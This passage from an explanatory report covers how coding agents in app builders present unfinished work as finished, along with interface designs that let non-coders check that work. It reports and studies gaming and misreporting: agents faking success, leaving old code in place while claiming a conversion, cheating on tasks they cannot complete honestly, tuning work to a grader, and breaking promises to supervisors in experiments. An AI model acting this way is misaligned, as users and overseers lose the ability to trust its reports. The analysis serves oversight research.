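These rates may not hold for apps made by non-coders in general. Many Claude Code users are programmers, and the sample includes only projects with public code, which excludes Lovable customers who never share theirs. The smallest apps are also missing. Deng and colleagues found similarly high rates in the Lovable and Claude Code groups, which makes it less likely that either product alone explains the result.

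### Would people have written safer apps?

None of this evidence shows that people would have done better. Deng and colleagues audited no human-written apps. They cite a figure of 3.74% of apps for broken access control, compared with 64% in their own sample, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a standard list of web security risks. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the data differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. Human-written apps would probably also show many flaws if each went through four AI audits and then attempted attacks.

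A control group can greatly change the conclusion, as it did when Hora, Montandon and Petrillo looked for tests in both vibe-coded and ordinary projects.

People also left data open long before agents wrote code for them. According to PPC Land, companies such as Verizon once exposed files through badly configured storage on Amazon's servers, and many security specialists partly blamed Amazon's confusing settings. App-building tools may have let many more people make the same mistake, which would greatly increase the number of leaks even if each app were no worse than one a beginner wrote by hand.

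Agents may also be improving at some kinds of security. SecurityWeek describes a study by Xint that found very few injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into an app through its input. Flaws that let one user reach another user's records were also much rarer than expected. Deng and colleagues, however, found injection flaws in 54% of the apps in their study. The results may differ because of the age of the apps or what each study counted as injection.

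An open database does not by itself show whether a person or an agent failed to secure it, so blaming a particular breach on vibe coding requires evidence of how the app was made. Moltbook's founder supplied that evidence himself, Red Access relied on the apps' web addresses, and Deng and colleagues used the marks that agents leave in a project's history.

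## Why do agents present unfinished work as finished?

The best-supported explanation is that training rewards work that looks finished to whoever scores it. Ordinary mistakes also lead to false reports, and the cause is often hard to identify from a single report.

### How an imperfect grader makes faking pay

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, another AI model or a person, and it can only score what it detects.

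Suppose a model practises on 100 tasks like adding confirmation emails to the physiotherapy clinic's app, and it can finish 60. On each of the other 40, it can either admit that it is stuck or write code that only displays "Confirmation sent" and report that the job is done. Each accepted solution earns one point. If the model fakes all 40, the grader catches 28 and accepts 12.

| What the model does when stuck | Points from the 60 tasks it can finish | Points from the other 40 | Total |
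|---|---|---|---|
| Admits failure, which earns nothing | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Fakes success; a caught fake earns nothing | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Fakes success; a caught fake costs half a point | 60 | −2 | 58 |
| Admits failure, which earns 0.4 points | 60 | 16 | 76 |

Without a penalty, faking earns 12 points more than honesty, even though the grader catches 70% of the fakes. Training would therefore make faking more common, although nobody wanted that and the model need not intend to deceive anyone.

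A half-point penalty is enough to reverse this, but only because the grader is fairly good. If it missed half of the fakes, faking would earn 70 points even with the penalty. In general, the penalty must exceed m/(1 − m) points, where m is the share of fakes the grader misses. That is about 0.43 points if it misses 30%, and 4 points if it misses 80%.

Giving points for admitting failure also works, but it makes finishing less worthwhile. If a finished task earns 1 point and an admission earns 0.4, the model gains only 0.6 points by finishing instead of giving up and admitting it. If it also loses points for long attempts, it may learn to give up early.

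*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which an AI judge scored a language model's written answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the explanation the question asked for. The judge could give these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had suspect answers regraded by a judge that had to quote the text meeting each criterion. An answer lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

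### Apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who often gives agents long and difficult tasks, calls the resulting behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could pause one job and work on another. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. The agent reported that it had deliberately kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

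Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and not saying so. He also finds agents reluctant to test a whole program from start to finish, perhaps because failed tests coincided with low scores in training. He sees these behaviors as a mix of habits that scored well, not a deliberate plan to deceive.

His evidence is mostly his own experience with two Claude models, on harder tasks than most people set. He admits that he often can't tell whether a model has a bad habit or lacks the ability.

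### An experiment on what models think is graded

A model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy the user whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so it is hard to show that a model is working for the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. None had received safety training.

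They trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one collection, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished by any means. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

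Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late copy's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewards. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

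Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later copies followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than early ones. But the results were mixed on some tests, including a set of ordinary programming exercises, which are closer to what an app builder's agent does.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but not how strong the effect is in a finished product, since developers give models safety training before release. Although o3 is now an old model, there are signs of the same effect in newer ones. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found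 signs that it was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

### When people are the graders

People can be poor graders too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check a program by running a couple of simple tests.

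Ten students who had programmed in Python then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the later programs, although these were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems the model got wrong both times, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. The later wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actually being correct, it improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

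Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, arguing that serious bugs may account for much of the effect. They mainly criticize a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The software had cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and the program that scored the answers was not given the story. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems, the model's answers became more accurate as its reward rose. Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that they had withheld the story from the scorer to imitate people with no time to read it.

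The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem, since about 30% of the task descriptions were cut short. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, and they doubted that the cuts explained most of the result. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a model rewarded for passing weak checks can get better at passing them without getting better at the job, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

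*AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a January 2026 guest article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, in which Jamie Twiss suggested that something like this was already happening to coding assistants. Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a program that failed because it used a column of data that did not exist, a problem that no change to the code could properly fix. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add a check for it, while newer ones tended to return code that ran and produced plausible but invented results.

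The same thing could happen at the clinic if the code for a monthly report added up a "fees" column that wasn't in the database. An agent could remove the error by adding up the row numbers instead. The manager would then see a total and have no reason to suspect it was meaningless.

Twiss conjectured that users had taught the models to present unfinished work as finished. If a model's developer treats accepted code as good code, and more and more inexperienced users accept anything that runs, training will favour code that runs over code that reveals a problem.

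This is plausible, and Wen and colleagues' programming result makes it slightly more plausible, but Twiss's test does not show it. He used only one small problem, and the test does not explain why the models behaved as they did. An automatic grader that rewarded code for running without errors could have produced the same behaviour with no users involved. OpenAI has also released several models since, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so his result may no longer hold.

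### How much is ordinary error

Some false reports can be explained by a model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, rather than by training incentives. On a long job, the model may lose track of what it has done. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window filled up. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete much less often.

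But Opus 4.6 also tended to stop early, often when its context window was only half to two-thirds full. Training may be partly responsible for this too. If a training attempt scored nothing when it ran out of space in the window, stopping early would have been safer. Limited space also cannot explain the false claims in OverclaimBench, where the files always fit in the window.

Agents can also pass on other agents' mistakes. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Some agents conclude too much from a partial check. One reported a service as "deployed and healthy" after a health check on the old version. In both cases, the agent may have had no sign that its report was false.

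If carelessness were the only cause, though, some agents should also report failure when they had succeeded. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted some claims of completion but no admissions of failure. Greenblatt also found that an agent that had skipped part of a job would typically say so at once if he asked whether it had followed all the instructions. The agent had the information it needed to report the gap, but it may not have compared its work with the request until he asked, so the false report could still have been an error.

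Results from OverclaimBench suggest that greater ability alone will not make agents' reports honest. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Luna and Terra, of which Sol is the most capable. Sol opened every file in 41 of 100 runs, compared with 22 for Luna and 18 for Terra. But when Sol left files unread, it disclosed this in only 3 of 59 runs, a rate similar to Luna's (3 of 78) and Terra's (8 of 82).

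### What developers measure

Developers now look for this behaviour and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card for Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic described six recurring kinds of failure, based on 886 real sessions inside the company. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

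Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how it will behave by having it rewrite replies in old conversations, and software labels any misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, but that such behaviour was still rare. The highest rate in the card's chart of misbehaviour was 0.00251, or about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

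More than one in 400 of the reports the clinic manager receives may be false. Yang and colleagues' much higher figure of 37% includes unfaithful claims of every kind, however minor. OpenAI's tasks also came from its own staff, and Transluce found far less overselling in its own staff's sessions than in public ones.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found about half as many cases of higher-severity misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Less severe cases were almost as common as before. A false "done" about a minor feature would probably count as less severe, so a customer might not notice much improvement.

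Anthropic has also reported progress. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. Greenblatt doubted that the improvement was large. On tasks impossible to complete honestly, the model still cheated about 20% of the time when told not to, much like earlier models. He also argued that agents misbehave most near the limit of their abilities, and that people set harder tasks as models improve. A model can therefore do better on a fixed set of tests while its users see no change.

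Even so, Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus. He expects the problems to last longest on work whose quality even experts disagree about.

### Training against false claims

Training with a better grader, one that demands evidence, penalises the fakes it catches or rewards admissions of failure, may not make a model honest in general. Højmark and colleagues point out that if the grader rewards honesty, a model that is honest only to please the grader will score as well as one that is honest in general, so training cannot favour the second. Penalising false claims may only teach the model to recognise when someone is checking. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges the related problem that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the tests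 can show.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the grader. During training, the developer tells the model that a certain shortcut is allowed. A model that then takes the shortcut is following instructions, so it is less likely to learn a general habit of ignoring what people want. Højmark and colleagues say this helps only partly, and Greenblatt finds that neither inoculation prompting nor similar methods have solved the problem in practice.

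### Non-coders as graders

Greenblatt expects AI companies to start using reinforcement learning on real customers' work, partly to fix these problems. If app builders' customers supply some of that feedback, the clinic manager will become one of the graders. No study has tested whether training on feedback from people who don't code produces more false reports than training on feedback from developers. Wen and colleagues used only experienced programmers and left open how less skilled judges would affect the results.

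Feedback from people who cannot read code would probably reward faking more than feedback from developers. Suppose an agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks, can fake the other 40, and earns a point for each task the reviewer accepts. If, to use invented rates, a developer misses 30% of fakes and a non-coder misses 80%, faking would earn 72 points from the developer and 92 from the non-coder, while honesty would earn 60 from either. In Virk and Liu's study, marketing professionals overlooked missing steps and sometimes objected to correct ones. Feedback like theirs would reward some bad work and penalise some good work.

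Developers also object in more useful detail. They may name the failed test or the wrong version, which lets a company trace the false claim. The manager might only type "it still doesn't work". If she hasn't noticed the fault, she might type nothing, and a company could easily mistake her silence for satisfaction.

Her feedback would still be valuable on matters she understands better than a developer, such as how long a new patient's appointment should last. A company could also learn from what she does later. If she goes back to a paper diary after three weeks, something was probably wrong with the app, but the company would still not know which of the agent's reports was false.

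## What can an interface show someone who does not read code?

The most useful thing an interface can show someone who can't read code is something that would look different if the app were broken. For the physiotherapy clinic's app, an email in the manager's own inbox is much better evidence than a video of the app displaying "Reminder sent", because an app that sends nothing can produce the same video.

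Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much better:

```
odds that it works, after the evidence
    = odds before  ×   chance of the evidence if it works
                       ----------------------------------------
                       chance of the evidence if it doesn't work
```

Suppose the manager thinks it 60% likely that the reminders work, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the message "Reminder sent" is equally likely whether or not they work, the fraction is 1, and she should still think it 60% likely after watching the video. If a reminder would reach her inbox 90% of the time with a working app and 2% of the time with a broken one, the fraction is 45, and receiving the email should make her about 98.5% sure.

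If the video makes her feel 95% sure, the interface has raised her trust without making her judgement more accurate. Explanations can have the same effect. Virk and Liu cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were wrong.

### Questions before the agent builds

Some faults begin before there is any code, because a short request leaves so much for the agent to decide. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe a system that gets these decisions from a user who could not write a specification. It works like this:

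1. The user types a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
2. A language model turns the job into a tree of topics. The five main branches are the product overview, the core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, the business rules, and the design of the user's experience.
3. The system takes one small topic at a time and asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
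4. The system condenses the answers into a short note, adds it to the notes from earlier topics, and revises the rest of the tree to fit.
5. When no topics remain, a model writes a requirements document from all the notes, and a coding agent can build from it.

For the clinic, one question might be how late a patient may cancel, with the options "any time", "up to 24 hours before" and "only by phone". The manager can answer that at once, although she might never have thought to mention it. If the next question is how the app should store backups, she can say she doesn't know instead of guessing.

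Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 cases based on real websites. For each one, a language model wrote a full requirements document, which stood for what the user secretly wanted, and broke it down into a list of separate requirements. The score is the share of these that the system's own document satisfied:

```
alignment score = (1/m) × [ I(1) + I(2) + ... + I(m) ]

m    = the number of requirements on the list
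I(i) = 1 if the document satisfies requirement i, otherwise 0
```

A document that satisfied 8 of 12 requirements would score 0.667. Another AI model did the scoring. Zhou and colleagues compared the tree with an ordinary conversation and with coding tools that received only the opening request:

| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
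|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree helped a lot with GPT-5 but very little with Claude, where it scored only 0.021 higher than Claude Code. The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight is over an ordinary conversation with Gemini, which did worse than asking no questions. The gain over Gemini CLI was 19%. With Claude, too, an ordinary conversation led to a worse document than no conversation, so how a system asks questions seems to matter more than whether it asks any.

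In these tests, an AI model played the non-expert user and answered from the secret document, whereas a real manager may not discover what she wants until a patient complains. The model gave the same answer as people on 67.7% of test questions. People agreed with one another on 72.2%, so the model imitated them fairly well by that measure.

Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The scores rose as this person answered more questions, but the test did not include a comparison with other methods. In a session about monitoring the speed of websites, the person answered two of three questions by accepting the recommended option. Accepting a recommendation saves effort, but the finished document then presents the model's choice as the user's. A manager who reads it later may think she made a decision when she only accepted a recommendation without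 much thought.

Better requirements led to better websites. Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from both kinds of document, and an AI judge found that sites built from the tree's documents satisfied 65.6% of the requirements, compared with 33.8% for sites built from the documents of a tool that had asked no questions.

The method helps people say what they want, but it does not let them verify what the agent built. Zhou and colleagues leave supervising code to future work. They also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding and that it is not meant for safety-critical uses. The manager would have a clear requirement that every patient gets a reminder, but no way to tell whether the app meets it. The document would be most useful to her if each requirement became a test.

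### Plans and permission requests

App builders already offer a simpler form of planning. In Lovable's *Plan mode*, the agent often asks clarifying questions before it proposes a plan. The user can select a passage in the plan and describe what to change, and Lovable keeps earlier versions for comparison. Each revision costs at least one credit, Lovable's billing unit, so users who read the plan carefully and request changes pay more.

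Replit's *Plan mode* produces a list of tasks, which the user can revise, cancel or approve. If she has the agent work in the background, Replit holds the agent's changes for her review unless she lets it apply them automatically. One of Replit's example plans includes criteria for deciding when a task is complete, which she could compare with the result.

Neither agent changes any code in these modes, which is a firmer limit than Lemkin's freeze. The limit ends when the user approves the plan, and Lovable then builds until it has completed the plan.

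The manager can judge the part of a plan that promises a reminder the day before each appointment. Lovable's plans also typically describe data models and APIs, the connections between programs, and she has no way to judge those. A plan reads the same whether or not the agent will carry it out properly, so approving a sensible one gives her little reason to be more confident in the finished app.

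The agent may also stop during the work to ask permission for a single action. In an example from Lovable's *Browser testing*, the agent needs an account to test pages behind a login. A card shows who the invented user would be, and the owner can choose "Always allow", "Allow once", "Never allow" or "Skip". She can understand both the request and its consequences without reading code.

Other requests give her less information to base a decision on. In a Google tutorial for Antigravity, the company's coding tool for developers, the agent asks to set up a programming environment and install components. The tutorial tells the learner to "give the permissions as needed", which is reasonable advice but doesn't help the learner decide when to refuse.

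When nearly every request is harmless, people tend to start approving them unread, which is called approval fatigue. As an invented example, suppose a build produces 50 requests, one of them dangerous, and the manager takes a minute to read each. Reading them all would take her 50 minutes and give her a 20% chance of recognising the dangerous one. Clicking "Allow" 50 times without reading would not be unreasonable.

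Nobody seems to have measured how quickly users of app builders start accepting every change. But Karpathy included this habit in his original description of vibe coding, even though he could read the changes. A button like "Always allow" reduces interruptions, but a tired user who clicks it once gives the agent standing permission.

An app builder could ask for approval only when an action reaches other people or the user cannot undo it, such as emailing patients, deleting records or publishing the app. The agent could do nearly everything else in a separate copy without asking. Each request could also state the action's effect in words the user understands. A manager who wants the work to continue is likely to approve "Apply database migration?", but "Delete 214 appointments? You may not be able to get them back" gives the manager a reason to stop.

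### Tests in the user's own words

An acceptance test is a check, stated in terms of what the user wants, that the app does a given thing in a given situation. The manager can write one without knowing any code:

```
A patient books Maria for Tuesday at 10:00.
Another patient tries to book Maria for Tuesday at 10:15.
The app refuses and offers other times.
Maria's list shows only the first patient.
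```

Base44, an app builder, is introducing an agent that tests apps in a real browser. According to Base44's *Testing your app's flows*, the user names a test and describes a scenario, and the agent carries it out. One tab then lists the problems the agent found, as warnings or critical issues, and another lists every step it took.

How useful the result is depends on how the scenario is described. Base44's own example is "Browse products, add one to cart, and complete checkout". This describes what a shopper does but not what should happen, so the agent has to decide whether the outcome was right. A shop that charged the wrong amount might pass. The last two lines of the clinic's test specify the right outcome in advance.

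Base44 also offers to write the tests from the app and the chat history. This saves the user from writing them from scratch, but it brings back the problem of tests that check for what the code already does, even if that is wrong. The manager should at least read the expected outcomes, which are in plain language, and correct any that don't match how the clinic works.

When the app's code has changed since a test last ran, Base44 labels the result "App changed since last run". Without that label, the manager might trust an old pass for a rule that a later change had removed, as happened in the workshop apps that Vir and colleagues studied. But Base44 cannot yet run tests on a schedule, so she has to start them herself. Each test run uses about one to four credits, so repeating 20 tests would use about 20 to 80 credits after every change.

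The tests run in a separate environment, which protects the clinic's real data. The agent signs in automatically, but it can't test the login form, enter a code from an email or click a link in one, so it probably can't confirm that a reminder has reached an inbox either. The manager could see a row of passed tests and think someone had checked the reminders, when the tests went no further than the message on the screen.

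### What researchers learned from spreadsheets

Non-programmers were writing faulty software, mostly in spreadsheets, long before app builders existed. The best-known attempt to help them test it is called "What You See Is What You Test". When a user sees a correct value, she ticks the cell. The system works out which parts of the formulas that value depended on and changes the colour of the cell's border from red (untested) through purple to blue (tested).

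Suppose a cell calculates a patient's bill and gives a discount after five sessions. The manager ticks the bill as correct for a patient with three sessions, and the border turns purple instead of blue because she has not yet checked a bill that includes the discount. She doesn't have to understand the formula to see that she should try another patient.

Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, report that end users in their earlier experiments tested spreadsheets more thoroughly and efficiently with this method. Thinking up test cases was still a serious obstacle, so the researchers added a feature that generates them. The computer suggests the inputs and the person judges the result. This would suit the clinic manager, who might never think of entering a patient with exactly five sessions but knows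 what that patient should pay.

A blue border shows that someone approved the values, but people can approve wrong values. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) suggests that people rarely test their finished spreadsheets because they are too confident in them. *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* reports that participants became less overconfident when they were told what percentage of students had made errors on the same task. An app builder could similarly show users how often a first version of a booking app has a broken feature, but they would still have to find the fault. Virk and Liu's participants missed many flaws even though they had a warning on every task.

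In another experiment with spreadsheet tools, people found and fixed more faults when they had hints and could explore freely, and they also judged their own performance more accurately.

Ticking correct values works only when the user knows what the correct values are. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how the answer changes when the input changes. The manager doesn't know next month's income, but adding ten bookings should not lower the app's forecast, and listing the therapists in a different order should not change it. *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?* reports an experiment on several real-world spreadsheets in which this method was highly effective at detecting faults. But a forecast that is always double the correct figure would pass both checks, and the manager would need help to think of better ones.

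Another approach is to show the steps of a calculation. Virk and Liu cite work on AI-generated spreadsheet code in which splitting the code into extra columns, each with an intermediate result, made people better at diagnosing faults. The clinic's app could do this for a bill:

| Sessions | Price per session | Discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $40 | $12 | $108 |

A bill that showed only "$108" would look plausible. With the steps visible, the manager can see that the app gave a discount to a patient who wasn't entitled to one. The steps are more specific than a prose explanation because each column contains a value she can compare with what she knows. She can also see where the fault is, so she can tell the agent which step is wrong instead of reporting only that the total is wrong.

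These methods should carry over best to the parts of an app that calculate something. In a spreadsheet, nearly everything that matters is a value in a cell. Much of what matters in the clinic's app, such as a sent email or a rule about who may read an appointment, never appears as a number on the screen.

### Recordings and walk-throughs

A user needs no technical knowledge to watch a recording of an agent using the app. Replit introduced testing in a real browser in September 2025 (*Agent 3 Launch*, 2025). According to Replit's *App Testing*, the user can watch the agent's cursor move around the app, or replay the session later and jump to a particular part. After testing, the agent summarises its tests and fixes the problems it found.

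The agent decides when enough has changed to need a test, and the testing feature is off in Replit's Free Mode. If the agent cannot get past a login, it asks the user to take over. Replit treats no response within ten minutes as "Skip", and the test ends if the agent needed the user's help to continue. A manager who missed the request because she was with a patient should see "staff pages not tested" next to the summary, because a recording of the tested pages might look complete.

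Lovable's agent can also test the preview by itself after changing the app's interface, but it tries faster checks first. It reports which page it checked, what the page showed and any errors in the browser. If someone is signed in to the preview, the agent tests as that person. At the clinic, that person would usually be the manager, who is supposed to see every appointment, so a successful test would not show whether a patient or a stranger could also see the appointments.

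Google's Antigravity produces what the company calls artifacts. *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* lists a plan and a task list before coding, the changed lines of code during it, and a walk-through of what the agent did afterwards. The tool can also supply screenshots and recordings. Google advises developers to "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", because scrolling through an agent's tool calls is tedious, and says the artifacts help to build trust. They are easier to read than logs, but the agent writes the walk-through, so it is another work report and may contain the same false claims.

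Google AI Studio, the app builder that the Romanian teacher used, runs on the same agent. Google lists "verified execution" among the agent's abilities, with a one-line explanation that the agent verifies code updates to reduce hallucinations. The user gets a live preview, the code, and a way to highlight part of the screen and describe a change, but the teacher would not be able to tell from any of these what the agent had verified.

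| Product | What the user sees | What it is good evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A recording of the agent using the app | The agent visited these pages and they responded this way | Whether anything happened outside the browser |
| Lovable | The steps of a browser test and a report of what each page showed | The preview worked for the user who was signed in | What other people can see or do |
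| Base44 | Problems found in a scenario, with the steps taken | The agent tried the scenario in a separate environment | Whether the agent judged the outcome correctly, and anything that depends on email |
| Google | A live preview and the code | The app responds to whatever the user tries | What the agent itself checked |

A screen recording can show a dead button, a blank page or a booking that disappears when the page reloads. It is also some evidence that the agent tested the app, and better evidence than a sentence in a work report. But it shows only what was on the screen, so a viewer can't use it to tell a real reminder from a fake one.

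Replit says the agent may also enter mock data, which is harmless if the recording is clearly labelled as containing it. Otherwise, the manager may see a convincing list of patients and not realise that the agent made them up.

Recordings can also help the agent. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk on Antigravity, a model that understands images can inspect the visible result and use it to improve the app. That should remove many visible faults before anyone sees them. The remaining faults will more often be invisible, so a smooth recording will be even weaker evidence that the app has no faults.

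Appearance can also mislead the people who use the finished app. Lovable advertises that its Google sign-in makes a product "feel polished and trustworthy". Patients who see a sign-in page may assume that the clinic's records are private even if the database is open to everyone.

A guided walk-through would give the manager better evidence if she did the testing herself than if she only read or watched it. The app builder could lead her through checks she might not think of, such as looking for a booking on a second device and trying to open the staff page after logging out. The checks would take a few minutes, and she would notice if any of them failed.

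### Errors that reach the owner, and undo

An app should show its failures to someone who can act on them. Fawzy and colleagues recommend that AI coding tools point out errors to less experienced users, explain them and indicate when a result is uncertain. For the clinic, a useful message would be "14 reminders failed because the email service rejected the app's key. Add a new key here."

Patients need a different message, such as "We could not send your confirmation. Please note the time." If the owner gets an alert for every small delay, she will learn to ignore the alerts, as people do with permission requests. It would be better to group them and warn her immediately only when patients are affected.

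Undo limits the damage when nobody notices a fault in time, but users may think it covers more than it does. On Lovable, every change creates a version, and the user can preview an earlier version before returning to it. Going back restores only the code, not the app's data. If the agent deletes Friday's appointments while changing the calendar, the manager can go back to the old calendar, but the appointments will still be missing.

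Replit restores more, but in two separate ways. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, returning to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory. It never changes the production database, which holds the clinic's real appointments. To restore those, the manager has to open the database settings, where she can return the data to any second within a set period, which is the past seven days by default. She can look at the old data before restoring it.

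Restoring the production database replaces all of the live data. If the manager goes back to Tuesday morning, she recovers the deleted appointments but loses every booking that patients have made since. Replit warns that she cannot then restore to a later point. A good confirmation screen would show how many appointments she will recover and how many she will lose, for instance "You will get back 31 appointments and lose 9". Without those numbers, a manager in a hurry could restore the old appointments without realizing that she will lose the new ones.

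Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* opens by telling users that "you never have to worry about losing your work", but explains much further down that a rollback does not restore the production database. It also says that a rollback leaves the development database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, which contradicts the newer *Data recovery*. Customers can hardly be expected to know what the rollback button will do when Replit's own pages disagree, so the button itself should show them.

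Even a perfect undo feature can only reverse changes inside the app. It can't recall a sent email or take back a patient's diagnosis once a stranger has seen it. A seven-day undo window also doesn't help if the manager only discovers a fault at the end of the month.

### A screen for the clinic's reminders

Suppose the clinic's app is supposed to email each patient at 5 pm on the day before an appointment. The agent used a placeholder key, so the email service rejects every message, but the app still marks each reminder as sent. The app builder could show the manager this:

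```
REMINDER EMAILS                                NOT CONFIRMED

What you asked for
  Every patient gets an email the day before, with the
  time of the appointment and the therapist's name.

Yesterday
  Patients who were due a reminder                        14
  Reminders your app marked as "sent"                     14
  Reminders the email service accepted from your app       0

  These numbers should match. Your patients have probably
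  not received their reminders.

Try it yourself
  We have made a booking for tomorrow with your email
  address. The reminder should arrive at 5 pm today.
  What time does it give for the appointment?   [       ]
  [ No email came ]

Not checked
  Reminders for appointments that patients have moved

[ See yesterday's patients ]    [ Ask the agent to fix this ]
```

The manager can see the problem from the three numbers without knowing what a key is. The second number comes from the app and would be 14 whether or not the reminders were real. The third comes from the email company, and the app builder should request it without using any code the agent wrote. This third number would also be zero if the agent had left a mock in place or had never connected an email service. Whether such outside records can be trusted is a separate problem, but the coding agent would not have produced this one.

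The button that lists yesterday's patients lets her phone the people who are due today, which is more urgent than the repair.

An email service can accept a message that gives the wrong time or ends up in a spam folder, so the screen also prompts her to check one reminder herself. The question is what time the email gives, because she could answer yes to "Did it arrive?" without checking. The app builder chose the time and does not show it on the screen, so she has to open the email to find it. The test booking should go through the same public page that patients use, under an ordinary name, because code that recognised it as a test could treat it differently.

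After the agent reports a fix, the heading should remain "Not confirmed" until new reminders have gone out and the manager has entered the right time. It should return to "Not confirmed" whenever the reminder code changes. The list of what nobody has checked should stay visible even after everything else has passed.

Some faults would still go unnoticed. If the app sent each reminder to the wrong patient, she would probably hear about it from a patient, because all three numbers would be 14 and her own test might be the only booking that day that came out right.

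No researcher has tested this screen. A fair experiment would give non-coders working and broken versions of the same app, with and without the screen, and record whether they found the fault and how confident they were that the app worked. If the screen made people more confident in the broken version as well as the working one, it would have failed, even if they liked it.

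## Which records can back up an agent's report?

A record can back up an agent's report only if the agent could not have altered it and it covers the version of the app that people will use. It also has to answer the question the user is asking. Developers use the word "provenance", meaning where something came from, for the answers to three different questions about an app:

- Did a person or an AI write this code?
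- What tests or other commands ran, on which version, and with what result?
- Where did the data on this screen come from?

Schemes for labelling AI-generated code mostly cover who wrote it, which matters least to someone who can't read code. The physiotherapy clinic's manager needs to know whether a test of the double-booking rule ever ran, and whether the names on today's list belong to real patients.

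### Who wrote the code

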